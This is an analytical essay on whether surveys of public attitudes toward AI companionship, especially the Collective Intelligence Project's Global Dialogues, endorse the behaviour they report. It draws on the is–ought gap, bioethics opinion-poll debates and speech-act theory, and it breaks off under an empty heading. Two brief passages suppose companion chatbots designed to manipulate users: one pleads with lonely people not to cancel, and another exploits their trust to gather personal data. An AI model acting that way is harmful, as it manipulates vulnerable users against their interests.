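# Does describing people's attitudes toward AI endorse the behaviour described?

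## The objection and the terms it turns on

Surveys of attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) ask members of the public how they use AI systems, how far they trust them and what they would find acceptable. Some now also ask whether an AI has ever seemed conscious to them, and about AI companionship, meaning the use of an AI system for friendship, romance or regular emotional support. Journalists and policymakers cite the results, and some organisations also use them to test AI models. Critics object that this work legitimizes the behaviour it reports. They worry that once researchers announce that many people turn to a chatbot for comfort, the practice starts to look normal, or even approved.

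### The posts and the comment

In February 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit research lab that works on public participation in decisions about AI, launched Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys with people in about 70 countries. Later that year its research director, Zarinah Agnew, published a blog post on the series' findings about emotional support, romance and consciousness. The post also announced that CIP was using "global perspectives on AI as ground truth for model evaluations". Ground truth is the data that testers treat as the correct answer when they score a model. One reader commented that the post was "extremely insightful". Another objected that it was "deeply irresponsible of this organization to normalize a fundamentally inappropriate use" of the technology.

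That second comment is a single line with no argument. The reader called a use of AI inappropriate, claimed that CIP had normalized it, and called CIP irresponsible, but did not name the use. Agnew's post also discusses "digital twins", AI models that stand in for people by predicting how they would answer, and someone could reasonably object to those too. Companionship is the more likely target because "normalize" fits it better.

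CIP published its main findings on companionship in three posts. The first, by Agnew, gives a figure on consciousness based on 1,023 answers, which fits the May 2025 round on human-AI relationships. Agnew also describes digital-twin tests as early work, and CIP's *Democracy and AI*, a review of the organisation's year, lists those tests among its new projects of 2025. The second post, *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, pools rounds from March, May and August 2025 and was online by late September. The third, *How the World Lives with AI*, sums up seven rounds and was out by February 2026, when Project Liberty's newsletter *Five AI paradoxes* (2026) presented it as a new study.

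### Who answered

Each round has about 1,000 participants, whom CIP recruits through Prolific, a company that supplies people for online research. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025) describes the procedure from Prolific's side. The company allots places to regions by population, so if 8.5% of the world's people live in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of the places go there. It also balances the sample by sex and country in regions where it has many members, and gives places to whoever signs up first in regions where it has few. Participants then spend about half an hour on Remesh, a discussion platform, answering questions in one of seven languages, writing out their own views and voting on statements.

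Banks calls the outcome "genuinely globally representative", which is also good advertising for Prolific, and CIP writes of "a representative sample of the globe". CIP's own Evan Hadfield has published a less flattering assessment. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, divides the world's population into cells, such as young women in Brazil, and compares each cell's share of the sample (*p*) with its share of humanity (*q*):

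GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

A score of 1 means a perfect match. Averaged over seven rounds, Global Dialogues scores 0.99 on gender and 0.83 on continent, but only 0.34 on country, gender and age combined, so about two-thirds of the sample's weight is in the wrong cells. Part of that mismatch is unavoidable because there are 2,699 cells, and even an ideally chosen sample of 1,000 would score only about 0.79. The rest reflects who is easy to recruit online, and rural people are especially scarce.

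Analysts can correct for this by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but this makes the estimates less precise. Hadfield calculates that, after weighting, an average round of 1,075 people is about as precise as a random sample of 189. For the May 2025 round, the equivalent is 233. By the usual formula, a finding of 17% with that effective sample size has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, compared with a little over two for 1,050 random answers. Weighting also cannot correct for differences between people who join an online research panel and people of the same age and sex who do not. Panel members probably use AI more than most people. Pillay's (2026) TIME article, *‘We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands’*, was more careful than CIP's post on this point, applying the figures to people who "regularly use AI" rather than simply to "people".

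None of this makes Global Dialogues unusually weak. The World Values Survey, a long-running academic project, has far larger samples and so much more precision, but it scores lower on Hadfield's index because it covers fewer countries. CIP's participant totals are hard to reconcile. The round sizes in Hadfield's paper add up to about 7,500 people, while *How the World Lives with AI* gives "more than 6,000" and *Democracy and AI* gives over 10,000 across six dialogues.

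### What they answered

The main figures on companionship, from *How the World Lives with AI*, are these:

| Finding | Share | What the answer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for emotional support at least monthly | 67% | Behaviour |
| Use it at least weekly | 43% | Behaviour |
| Use it daily | 15% | Behaviour |
| Find AI companions acceptable for lonely people | 54% | Attitude |
| Find AI romantic partners acceptable | 17% | Attitude |
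| Would personally consider a romance with an AI | 11% | Hypothetical choice |
| Have felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious | 36.3% | Impression |
| Fear that children will become emotionally dependent on AI | 87.4% | Worry |
| Support actively discouraging children's attachment to AI | 73.1% | Attitude |

Respondents in the table agree most strongly on cautious views. Far more of them want adults to discourage children's bonds with AI than accept AI romance. While 17% accept such romance, the other 83% disapproved, were unsure or had no view. Banks adds that 55% of participants in the early rounds expressed concern about forming intimate connections with AI, while nearly half were using it for emotional support every week. Most participants in the May 2025 round did not believe that AI genuinely cares about them, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More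 people trust chatbots than elected leaders*.

People are protective of children, but 80.7% still see AI as a valuable educational tool. They are more relaxed about AI for older people. When CIP asked about AI for a lonely older person, only 12.6% said the risks generally outweigh the benefits, and nearly a third said it depends on the individual. Parents are more likely than non-parents to use AI companions themselves (54.5% to 42.2%).

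CIP also emphasises regional differences. On AI's effect on personal relationships, agreement ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. But Central Asia has about 1% of the world's population, so a proportional sample of 1,000 would include about ten people from there, and a percentage based on ten people means little. Rates of use also vary considerably between surveys. *Use of AI for emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of respondents in France and 59% in the UK use AI for this purpose, while the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) reports that 27% of American internet users have social interactions with chatbots.

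The 36.3% figure on consciousness needs the most care because CIP's question combined two experiences, feeling understood and sensing a conscious mind, which its summaries shorten to a belief that the AI is or might be conscious. At most, the figure measures perceived consciousness, the impression that an AI is conscious. A person can have that impression and reject it a moment later. Counting impressions can't settle whether any AI is in fact conscious. In *Growing reports of conscious AI from chat interactions*, researchers who study the question judge that today's systems are probably not conscious, though nobody can be certain, and that they are very good at appearing to be. Agnew also reports what people say would persuade them that an AI is conscious. Spontaneous questions that suggest curiosity were named by 58.3% and learning over time by 54.3%, compared with 36.5% for statements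 of empathy.

### Surveys, evals and two kinds of claim

An attitude survey asks many people the same questions and counts the answers. An attitude here is a person's reported evaluation of something, such as calling AI romance acceptable. Asking everyone the same questions makes the answers comparable but loses detail. "Acceptable" may mean "admirable" to one respondent and "none of my business" to another, and both tick the same box. The problem is worse when a survey covers many countries. Gallup is polling more than 140 countries about AI in 2026. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho explain that Gallup expects to find many people who have heard of AI but never used it, so a question that is clear in one country may confuse people in another.

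Criticism of AI surveys predates the comment on CIP's blog and has mostly concerned method and power. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. In 38 of them, the researchers took no feedback from participants while designing the study, and the 14 that claimed representative samples used the word "representative" inconsistently. Tahaei and colleagues named CIP's earlier work among the surveys that AI companies use, and warned against asking the public for its views merely to justify a technology. They object that surveys may misrepresent people. The reader who commented on CIP's blog raises a different objection, which would apply even if every percentage were exact.

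In Agnew's post, "model evaluations" means what AI researchers call evals, which are repeatable tests that score how an AI model behaves. A tester writes a set of prompts, collects the model's responses and marks them against a standard. CIP's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* divides evals into tests of raw problem-solving (such as mathematics or coding), tests of risks (such as misuse), and tests of performance in a particular setting or culture. For a mathematics problem, the standard is the right answer. If the task is to predict what people in Kenya think about AI, the standard can be survey answers. The digital-twin tests that Agnew describes are of this second kind. They score a model on how well it predicts a group's views, whether or not it would express those views itself.

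The dispute depends on the difference between descriptive and normative claims. A descriptive claim is about what people do, feel or believe, for example that 43% of respondents use AI for emotional support every week. A normative claim is about what is right, acceptable or ought to be done, for example that people should take their troubles to friends instead. Better data can correct a descriptive claim, but a normative claim needs a different kind of reason, such as one about harm or about what makes a friendship valuable.

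Attitude surveys can be mistaken for endorsements because they report normative opinions. The statement "17% of respondents consider AI romance acceptable" is descriptive, and a person who thinks such romances harmful can believe it without contradiction. But it shares most of its words with the normative claim "AI romance is acceptable", and a hurried reader may come away with a vague sense that the survey makes that claim too.

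"Normalize" also blurs the line between description and endorsement. To normalize a behaviour is to make it seem ordinary or acceptable, intentionally or not. Saying that a post normalizes something therefore describes its effects, but people rarely use the word for changes they welcome. In *How the World Lives with AI*, CIP expects a "cultural battle" over intimacy as early adopters "normalize the behavior", and writes that adults "are normalizing AI intimacy for themselves". The commenter applies the word to CIP rather than to the users.

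### What "endorse" could mean

In the plainest sense, to endorse a behaviour is to state approval of it. CIP does not recommend AI romance, or relying on a chatbot for comfort, in any of the three posts. Agnew came closer in the TIME article, arguing that society should make it easier for people to connect with one another and should not try to "limit or demonize" their relationships with AI. Agnew added that prohibitions on things people find meaningful tend to go badly. No survey could establish this normative claim about how society should respond to these relationships, but someone could accept it and still advise a friend against one.

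A writer can also imply approval through word choice and through what comes first. A reader could hear approval in Agnew's remark that the public is "surprisingly open to digital intimacy", or in CIP's phrase "emotional infrastructure", which makes a habit sound like a public utility. But CIP uses the same phrase to raise an alarm. Agnew writes that people rely on these systems "often without the durability standards we expect from critical infrastructure", and CIP's second post calls the split between trust in chatbots and distrust of their makers "a massive vulnerability". CIP's researchers also told Project Liberty about users who depend on AI in private and hide it from family members and therapists. Whether the posts seem to approve may therefore depend on how far someone reads.

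Describing a behaviour can lead to more of it without anyone approving of it. Someone who has felt embarrassed about confiding in a chatbot might read that 43% of people do so weekly, feel less odd and do it more often, even if CIP expressed strong disapproval in every paragraph. An enthusiastic post might have no such effect if nobody read it. Finding out whether the effect occurs requires evidence about readers, which CIP's prose can't provide.

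An organisation may also endorse a behaviour by building approval of it into a system. If a developer trained or tested a companion chatbot so that it scored higher for welcoming romance, because 17% of people accept it, the chatbot would act on that attitude with every user, including those who reject it. Testing whether a model can predict the 17% figure does not build in that approval. Agnew's announcement about ground truth makes this sense of endorsement relevant to CIP, but the term "ground truth" alone does not show which behaviour a test rewards.

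Finally, legitimation occurs when other people use a finding as a reason to treat a practice as justified, whatever its publisher thinks. A company that sells AI companions to isolated people could quote the 54% who find them acceptable for the lonely, and a legislator who wants to keep such products away from children could quote the 73.1% from the same page.

The reader's comment could be true in one of these senses and false in another. Suppose that CIP approves of nothing it reports, but its posts lead some readers to rely on chatbots more. CIP has then helped to normalize the practice without stating approval of it. The word "irresponsible" does not require bad intent either, since people also use it for someone who ignores a foreseeable effect. But the effect has to be real, or at least likely, and the use has to be inappropriate. The commenter assumed that the use was inappropriate,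 and most of CIP's respondents might disagree, at least about emotional support for adults.

CIP says its purpose is to give the public influence over AI. *Global Dialogues*, the project's founding page, objects that a small share of the people whom AI will affect make the decisions about it, and proposes to collect the public's values and experiences and use them "to steer model development and AI policy". *Democracy and AI* sets out a continuous loop from public input to shared norms, evaluations and model behaviour, and back to public input. Promoting companionship is not among CIP's aims, and one of its evals, built with mental health professionals, tests how models handle suicidality, child safety and psychotic symptoms. CIP can therefore fairly say that it never recommended AI romance, but not that it only reports numbers and has no part in how they are used.

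## From "people accept it" to "it is acceptable"

A reader can get from CIP's figures to approval of AI companionship without any recommendation from CIP, simply by drawing an inference. In its shortest form, the inference is:

1. 17% of respondents find AI romantic partners acceptable.
2. Therefore, AI romantic partners are acceptable.

The first statement is descriptive and the second is normative. The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality make a series of statements about what is, then switch to statements about what ought to be, and never explain the switch. On the usual reading of Hume, purely descriptive premises cannot guarantee a normative conclusion. The 17% figure could be exactly right and AI romance could still be wrong, so the argument is invalid as it stands. An extra premise repairs it:

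1. 17% of respondents find AI romantic partners acceptable.
2. If at least 17% of people find a practice acceptable, then it is acceptable.
3. Therefore, AI romantic partners are acceptable.

The conclusion now follows from the two premises. But the new premise is normative, so no survey could establish it. It is also absurd, because more than 17% of people can easily support each side of a divisive question such as the death penalty, and both sides can't be right.

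Critics of AI companionship make the same mistake in the opposite direction if they argue that AI romance is wrong because 83% of respondents did not call it acceptable.

Surveys can still be relevant to ethics despite Hume's point, because descriptive facts can support a moral conclusion when a normative premise connects the two. Philosophers call this a bridging premise. At least four such premises have some plausibility here, and each calls for different evidence from a survey.

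### Four ways to bridge the gap

One possible premise is that majorities have democratic authority, so society should permit whatever most people accept. Most people don't accept AI romance, so the premise doesn't support it. The premise fits CIP's other finding better, that 54% consider AI companions acceptable for lonely people. But democratic authority normally comes from a procedure in which citizens can hear the arguments, vote as equals and replace their representatives. A thousand online participants from about 70 countries are not an electorate. Even a proper vote settles only what the law should be, and a legislature can legalize adultery without approving of it. A liberal might reply that adults should be free to have AI partners whatever the majority thinks, as long as they harm nobody else. That is a serious argument, but its strength doesn't depend on how many people accept the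 practice.

Someone might instead treat shared moral judgements as evidence of moral truth, much as agreement among witnesses is evidence of what happened. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, made this idea precise in 1785. Suppose people judge a yes-or-no question independently, each with the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single person, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. With 1,001 people, the majority is right about 74% of the time if each person is right 51% of the time, but only about 26% of the time if each is right 49% of the time. In the second case, a larger group does even worse.

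The argument from shared judgement therefore works only if people judge the question reliably and don't all make the same mistake for the same reason. It is hard to be confident of either for AI romance, since many respondents have probably never known anyone with an AI partner. If they are reliable, the 17% figure counts somewhat against the practice. How strongly depends on how many of the other 83% disapproved rather than being unsure.

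Acceptance also affects whether a policy will work. Agnew's warning about prohibitions was an argument of this kind. If a government wants a rule that people will follow, it should take account of what they accept, but that can't show that the rule is worth having. The argument also requires evidence about attitudes to the rule itself, whereas CIP asked about the practice, and a person who disapproves of AI romance may still oppose a ban.

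General attitudes can be misleading, as organ donation shows. Schicktanz, Schweda and Wynne (2011) point out in *The ethics of ‘public understanding of ethics’* that surveys find most people accept donation, and that advocates of presumed consent cite this as support. Under presumed consent, doctors may take organs from anyone who did not object while alive. But far fewer people carry a donor card than say they accept donation.

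The remaining premise is that acceptance shows what serves people's wellbeing. Preference utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects. But people can call something acceptable without wanting it. In CIP's results, 17% accept AI romance but only 11% would personally consider it. Even a preference can be a poor guide to wellbeing if it rests on a mistake about the consequences, as when someone expects a chatbot to relieve their loneliness and it makes them lonelier. Researchers would have to follow users over time to find out whether this happens. Testimony from people who have AI partners would also be more useful than the opinions of people who don't.

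### The argument over opinion polls in bioethics

Bioethicists, who study moral questions in medicine and biology, have argued about these premises since at least the 1990s, because many of them survey doctors, patients and the public. Some policies seem to rest on public opinion alone. Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference*, give the example of Britain's fertility regulator, which rejected letting parents choose a child's sex for social reasons. They also cite bans on voluntary assisted dying in the United States, the UK and Australia, even though large majorities there wanted to allow it. Anyone who thinks public opinion should have decided one of these questions but not the other needs a premise that explains the difference.

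Sceptics call the reliance on surveys "ethics by opinion poll" and hold that attitude research can never justify a moral judgement by itself. The obvious theoretical problem is Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". They also object that the answers depend on whom researchers ask and how they phrase the question, and that a ticked box does not record the respondent's reasons. In practice, a hospital or legislature would also have to decide whose attitudes to count, and what to do if next year's survey came out differently.

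The sceptics still see several uses for attitude studies. Some ethical theories require data, and the theory determines how much, what kind, and what role it plays in the argument. A utilitarian needs to know how strongly people want something, while someone who believes in an absolute right to refuse treatment doesn't need to count how many people agree. Surveys can also help put a decision into practice once ethicists have justified it in some other way, and they can reveal moral problems that ethicists have overlooked. For example, CIP's report that some users hide their dependence on AI from their therapists alerts clinicians to a possible problem, though it doesn't establish who, if anyone, is doing something wrong.

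Schicktanz and colleagues want public views to have a larger role. Most sceptics could accept the part of their case that is about method. They note, for instance, that statistics on living organ donors showed an imbalance between men and women, which raised questions about exploitation that transplant ethicists had not discussed. Empirical research can also test the prediction in a "slippery slope" argument that permitting one practice will lead people to a worse one.

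Their more ambitious claim is that public views help to justify moral conclusions. They answer the is–ought objection by pointing out that many prominent moral theories already require ethicists to take account of the people a decision affects. Preference utilitarianism counts those people's preferences, and the discourse ethics of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas treats a norm as legitimate only if everyone it affects could rationally consent to it. Ethicists can't work out what these people prefer or could consent to by reflection alone, because a healthy and financially secure academic may be unable to imagine the position of someone who is poor or chronically ill.

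Schicktanz and colleagues support this with focus groups on organ transplantation. Most earlier research had counted only patients who needed an organ as affected, and had treated everyone else as potential donors whose reluctance was an obstacle. Lay participants objected to being seen as a kind of public organ reservoir. They asked why doctors should treat a brain-dead person's body this way when the law respects people's wills after death. A survey that asked only whether donation is acceptable would probably have missed this argument.

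This is a good answer to Hume, but it uses a moral theory as the bridging premise, and that theory limits which evidence counts. Rational consent from everyone affected is a far more demanding standard than agreement from 54% of an online sample. Schicktanz and colleagues therefore favour methods in which people give reasons and respond to each other's, such as citizen conferences. In a separate paper, *The relevance of affected persons, the public, and deliberation*, Schicktanz warns that opinion polls may replace deliberation and argument. Global Dialogues is better than an ordinary poll in this respect because participants also write out their views, but quoting the 17% on its own leaves out their reasons.

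### How much a shared judgement counts

Earp and colleagues take a more experimental approach. In a typical study, researchers give two groups stories that are identical except for one detail, then compare the groups' moral judgements. The researchers assign the versions at random, so a difference in the average answer is probably due to that detail. Earp and colleagues accept that the most popular conclusion is not always the best justified, and they describe four strategies for using such results in a moral argument.

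The simplest, which they call parsimony, gives a judgement some weight if the relevant people make it consistently, though other reasons can outweigh it. Earp and colleagues illustrate this with a study by John Beverley and James Beebe about a child who will die without a tissue donation. Participants based a parent's responsibility to donate mainly on whether the parent was uniquely able to help, and much less on the biological relationship. The study doesn't refute a philosopher who thinks the duty comes from biology, but that philosopher has to explain why most people see it differently. Parsimony gives AI romance little support, because 17% acceptance is hardly a consistent judgement in its favour.

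Debunking works in the other direction and removes weight from a judgement. Earp and colleagues set out the argument in a form that makes the bridging premise explicit:

1. A psychological process that factor F substantially influences produces the judgement.
2. If such a process produces a judgement, the judgement is unreliable unless something else supports it.
3. Therefore, the judgement is unreliable unless something else supports it.

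In one experiment, participants watched the same video of a child having a finger pricked for a blood sample. Those who thought the child was called Samuel rated the pain as worse than those who thought the child was called Samantha. This is a reason to distrust any judgement that boys and girls with similar injuries need different pain treatment.

Debunking can also fail. Lay people tend to say that a doctor who ends a life "killed" the patient if the patient wanted to live, and "let the patient die" if the patient wanted to die. Bioethicists usually draw the line between acting and failing to act, so they might suspect that lay people don't understand the medical details. But David Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues found that doctors and medical students made very similar judgements, which suggests that ignorance doesn't explain them. Researchers could test attitudes to AI romance in a similar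 way, for example by calling the same partner "a chatbot" or "an AI companion". If acceptance changed a lot, the 17% figure would partly reflect the wording.

When experts and the public disagree, researchers can try what Earp and colleagues call triangulation, which means adjusting one view or both until they fit together. Roseanna Sommers found that lay people tend to think someone can give meaningful consent even when another person has deceived them. Medical law generally takes the opposite view. The difference matters in practice because lay people serve on juries that may have to decide whether someone consented. Courts could give jurors clearer instructions, legislators could change the legal concept, or both. We can't choose between these options from Sommers's data alone, because the choice depends partly on what the concept of consent is for.

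The last strategy, pluralism, gives comparable weight to conflicting judgements if each survives scrutiny. Ivars Neiders and Vilius Dranseika described the stages of dying to participants and asked at which stage they would want doctors to declare them dead. Most chose one of three stages that match the main definitions of death in bioethics, two based on the brain and one on the heart and lungs. Neiders and Dranseika concluded that letting people choose a definition, within reason, fits best with how lay people think. Of the five cases, this is the closest to AI companionship, because it also concerns a personal matter on which people differ. But as Earp and colleagues acknowledge, the results support letting people choose only on the assumption that they should be free to do so. Someone who thinks that AI companions harm their users would reject that assumption.

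### When bioethicists disagree with the public

In 2024 Leah Pierson and colleagues published a survey of American bioethicists that showed how far their views differ from the public's. They contacted 1,713 people who had presented at the field's main US conference in 2021 or 2022, or who belonged to a US bioethics training programme. Of these, 824 (48%) completed the survey, according to Pierson's online summary, *Survey: bioethicists’ views on bioethical issues*. In *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024) compare the results with their own survey of 200 authors and editors from bioethics and medical ethics journals.

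| Practice | US bioethicists who call it permissible | Journal authors and editors who agree | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 87% | 77.5% | 7% find it acceptable always, 24% in most cases |
| Assisted dying | 59% | 73.5% (asked about active euthanasia) | About half |
| Paying for organs | 15% | Not reported | About half |

The figures for the public, from Gregg (2024), *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion*, are only a rough guide because Pierson and colleagues took them from other polls with different questions. CMDA's *At the Table or On the Menu*, from a Christian medical association, notes that differences in method rule out a direct comparison on organ payments. Still, a gap between 15% and about half is probably too large to be due to wording alone.

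Pierson suggested two explanations for such gaps to the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck. Years of reading and thinking about an issue may lead bioethicists to different conclusions, or the field may have attracted people who already had different views. If study changed their minds, their judgements may deserve extra weight as evidence, but they don't if the field merely attracted people who already held those views. The survey can't separate the two explanations, though it did find that 87% of its respondents were liberal to some degree and 81% were white.

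Pierson and colleagues see the gap as a problem, partly because patients may not accept recommendations from people whose values differ so much from their own. Gregg disagrees, arguing that bioethicists should want to agree with the public only after people have been able to learn the science and discuss the arguments. Gregg thinks bioethicists who defer to popular views merely to win trust are doing their job badly, and says that bioethicists have specialist training and are less prone to emotional bias.

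The experts do have the training, but Gregg gives no evidence that they are more objective, and the survey by Räsänen and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it. In that survey, 60.5% of religious believers rejected the claim that abortion is permissible, compared with 10% of atheists. One side may still have the better arguments. But if experts divide this sharply by religious belief, a majority view among them may be better evidence of who joined the profession than of whether abortion is permissible.

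In *Bridging the Gap Between Bioethicists and the Public*, Metselaar, Inguaggiato and Racine (2024) agree with Pierson and colleagues that the gap is a problem, but doubt that telling the public more about bioethicists' views will close it. They want patients, clinicians and citizens to help carry out the research and interpret the data. They also insist that ethicists can't simply represent public opinion, because moral inquiry would make no sense if there were nothing to discover beyond what people already think.

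In *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey*, Toby Schonfeld (2024) replied as president of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, which runs the conference. Schonfeld notes that even Pierson and colleagues admit that their results do not show which views are correct. Schonfeld also questions the sample, because by one estimate as many as 32,000 people do ethics work in US hospitals, and most of them are outside the academic circles that the survey reached. Some members want the society to take official positions where bioethicists broadly agree, but Schonfeld resists this because members who disagree would no longer have equal standing to speak. An organisation that adopted a survey's majority view as its official position would be endorsing that view, which the researchers did not do by reporting it.

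Readers who commented on Pierson's summary drew opposite lessons from it. One argued that people should move at least somewhat towards the views of a group that has spent years on the subject. Another trusted bioethicists less because 87% of them consider abortion permissible but only 22% say the same of choosing embryos for traits such as eye colour. Others replied that these views are compatible, because abortion involves a woman's interest in controlling her own body and choosing between embryos doesn't. To settle the disagreement, the readers had to discuss abortion and embryo selection themselves, not just the percentages.

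### From driverless cars to AI companions

Researchers collected public moral judgements about machines before chatbots became popular companions. In the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, millions of people chose online whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Participants tended to favour the young over the old. Critics objected that people can't decide whom a car may kill by counting preferences, and a German government commission had already ruled out choosing victims by age or sex.

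Earp and colleagues use the experiment to show why the reason behind a preference matters. They imagine a similar study in which participants prefer to save women over men. The preference could be plain sex discrimination, or it could come from living in a society that has far too few women and suffers from the shortage. Researchers could test which explanation is right by asking the same people about a society in which women outnumber men. Without that test, an engineer who programmed the preference into a car would not know whether they had built in sex discrimination or a response to the shortage.

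Brian Earp, Madeline Reinecke and colleagues have since begun to study what people expect from relationships with AI. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework, which distinguishes four functions a relationship can serve: care (helping without expecting a return), transaction (fair exchange), hierarchy, and mating (sex and romance). A relational norm is an expectation that a certain kind of relationship should or should not serve one of these functions.

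In earlier research on human relationships, Americans expected siblings to show each other a lot of care, with little hierarchy or exchange and no romance. Profiles of expectations like this one also predicted other participants' moral judgements. People thought it worse to refuse a reasonable order in relationships with strong hierarchy norms, such as boss and employee, and worse to neglect someone's emotional needs in relationships with strong care norms, such as friendship. The profiles predicted these judgements better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

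The team has now extended the method to AI. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025) surveyed 432 American adults, matched to the population by gender. Participants imagined a world ten years in the future and considered seven relationships, including close friends, romantic partners, and teacher and student. Some read about two humans and others about a human and a superintelligent AI. They then rated how far each party should or should not behave in line with each of the four functions.

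Participants tended to resist care and romance in relationships with AI, even where they strongly endorsed them between humans. They also wanted people to keep at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship, so that a human student should have equal standing with an AI teacher. The preliminary report doesn't give percentages, which makes it hard to compare with CIP's. It does describe some similarities between the human and AI versions, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

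*D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

Here *F*₁(*x*) is the share of participants who gave a rating of *x* or lower for the human version, and *F*₂(*x*) is the same share for the AI version. *D* is the largest gap between the two, so 0 means the ratings have the same distribution and 1 means they do not overlap. *D* was 0.08 for romantic behaviour between teacher and student, which participants rejected in both versions, and 0.15 for exchange between romantic partners.

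Reinecke and colleagues treat both as similar because neither gap was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. If half of the 432 participants rated each version, a gap of 0.15 would have been significant without the correction (*p* below 0.02), and the correction raised *p* to the reported 1.00. The finding that people resist AI romance is better supported, since the two versions differed most on romance.

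Reinecke and colleagues conclude that behavioural science should inform the design of "socially acceptable AI systems". This could mean systems that people will in fact accept, or systems that deserve their acceptance. If it means the first, the premise about workability is enough. People may reject an AI that violates their expectations, so a developer who wants them to use it should know what those expectations are. The second meaning requires a reason to think that the expectations are correct or good for people, which the short report on the survey doesn't give.

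Reinecke and colleagues are more careful in their longer paper on the research programme. They define appropriate norms as those that are "ethically justified and pragmatically workable", which keeps the two standards separate. They also write that empirical data "can inform, but cannot on their own determine, ethical prescriptions". They propose moving from data to recommendations by using the strategies of Earp and colleagues, along with a procedure that combines public preferences and expert judgements with ethical principles. The related paper *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) also presents how people apply human norms to AI as a descriptive question.

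The same data could therefore support opposite designs. Reinecke and colleagues suggest responding with stricter data protection or better user education when users treat a chatbot as a friend and tell it too much, but they warn that someone could also design a chatbot to exploit that trust and collect personal information. They also point out that norms change. A century ago, doctors made decisions with little input from patients, and medicine has since moved towards shared decision-making. A medical assistant built around the old expectations would have satisfied many patients of the time, but their satisfaction would not have shown that patients should have so little say.

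### Why consciousness is different

Whether an AI is conscious is a question of fact, even if nobody yet knows how to answer it. The share of people who believe a chatbot is conscious could rise from 30% to 60% without any change in the chatbot. A vote could not make it conscious, and the belief could be comforting or politically convenient and still be false. Of the four bridging premises, only the one about evidence has an equivalent here, since many people may believe that an AI is conscious because they have noticed something real.

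People's impressions that an AI is conscious are weak evidence that it is, because they depend partly on how the system talks. Language models learn to talk from text that conscious people wrote, so they could talk convincingly about feelings whether or not they had any. This reasoning has the same form as a debunking argument. Some philosophers might give this behaviour more weight, but they would have to argue from the behaviour itself, and the number of users it has convinced would add little.

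Researchers who study these impressions often make the distinction themselves. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* quotes a researcher, Zhang, explaining that their study measured whether people attribute moral emotions to chatbots and does not show that chatbots have them. Reinecke and colleagues assume on theoretical grounds that AI isn't sentient, meaning able to feel, and won't be for the foreseeable future. They measure participants' beliefs about sentience separately. They also cite evidence that people may act as though an AI wants money while saying that it doesn't, so even a person's own belief can be hard to determine.

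Whether an AI companion makes its users lonelier over a year is also a factual question, and the answer does not depend on how many people approve of it. But attitudes can help make behaviour within a relationship acceptable. Teasing a friend may be fine because both people take it as affection, and the same words would be an insult if either of them took them differently. Similarly, what users expect of an AI companion and what they have agreed to can affect whether it treats them well, although their beliefs can't in the same way affect whether it is conscious.

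Beliefs about consciousness can still matter for policy. Reinecke and colleagues expect that people who believe an AI has its own welfare will be more likely to think humans should care for it. A company could exploit this by designing a companion that begs lonely users not to cancel their subscriptions. A regulator considering a ban on such pleas would want to know how many users believe they are sincere, because those users are the easiest to manipulate. CIP's combined figure of 36.3% is too broad to provide that number.

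## What surveys do besides describe

A reader who never confuses "people accept it" with "it is acceptable" could still object to CIP's posts. They might think CIP conveyed approval by how it presented its figures, or that the posts changed how people behave. The philosopher J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) supplied the usual tools for telling these two complaints apart.

Austin began by contrasting two kinds of utterance. Someone who says "the door is open" makes a statement that is true or false. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" makes a bet, which doesn't describe anything and so can't be false, although it can fail, for instance if nobody takes it up. But Austin soon dropped the contrast, as Ortmann explains in *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?*. A person who states that the door is open is also doing something, perhaps reminding someone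 to close it.

Austin therefore distinguished three things people do when they speak. They utter words with a meaning (the locutionary act). In doing so, they do something that others recognise by convention, such as warning or promising (the illocutionary act). They also affect people, for example by frightening them (the perlocutionary act). Ortmann's example is an epidemiologist who states that the reproduction number of a disease is above 1, meaning that each infected person infects more than one other on average. The epidemiologist may be warning a government, which is an illocutionary act, and may cause people to stay at home, which is a perlocutionary act.

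The complaints about CIP separate in the same way:

- In publishing the 17% figure, CIP approved of AI romance.
- By publishing the 17% figure, CIP made AI romance more common or more accepted.

We can assess the first claim by reading what CIP wrote and knowing how people normally understand that kind of writing, but we need evidence about readers to assess the second.

For Austin, which act a speaker has performed depends mainly on convention. But Neblo, Minozzi and Green identify the act with the speaker's goal in *How We Do Things with Surveys*, a 2025 paper that applies Austin's theory to opinion polls. If goals decide the matter, CIP is the best authority on whether it endorsed anything. Convention seems the fairer standard, because people can't escape a promise by saying they didn't mean it. It also gives CIP some protection, since by convention someone who reports a percentage vouches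 for the count and doesn't side with the people counted. Newspapers report how many voters support each party, and nobody assumes the newspapers support every party. Any approval in CIP's posts must therefore come from the words around the numbers.

### Taking for granted and hinting

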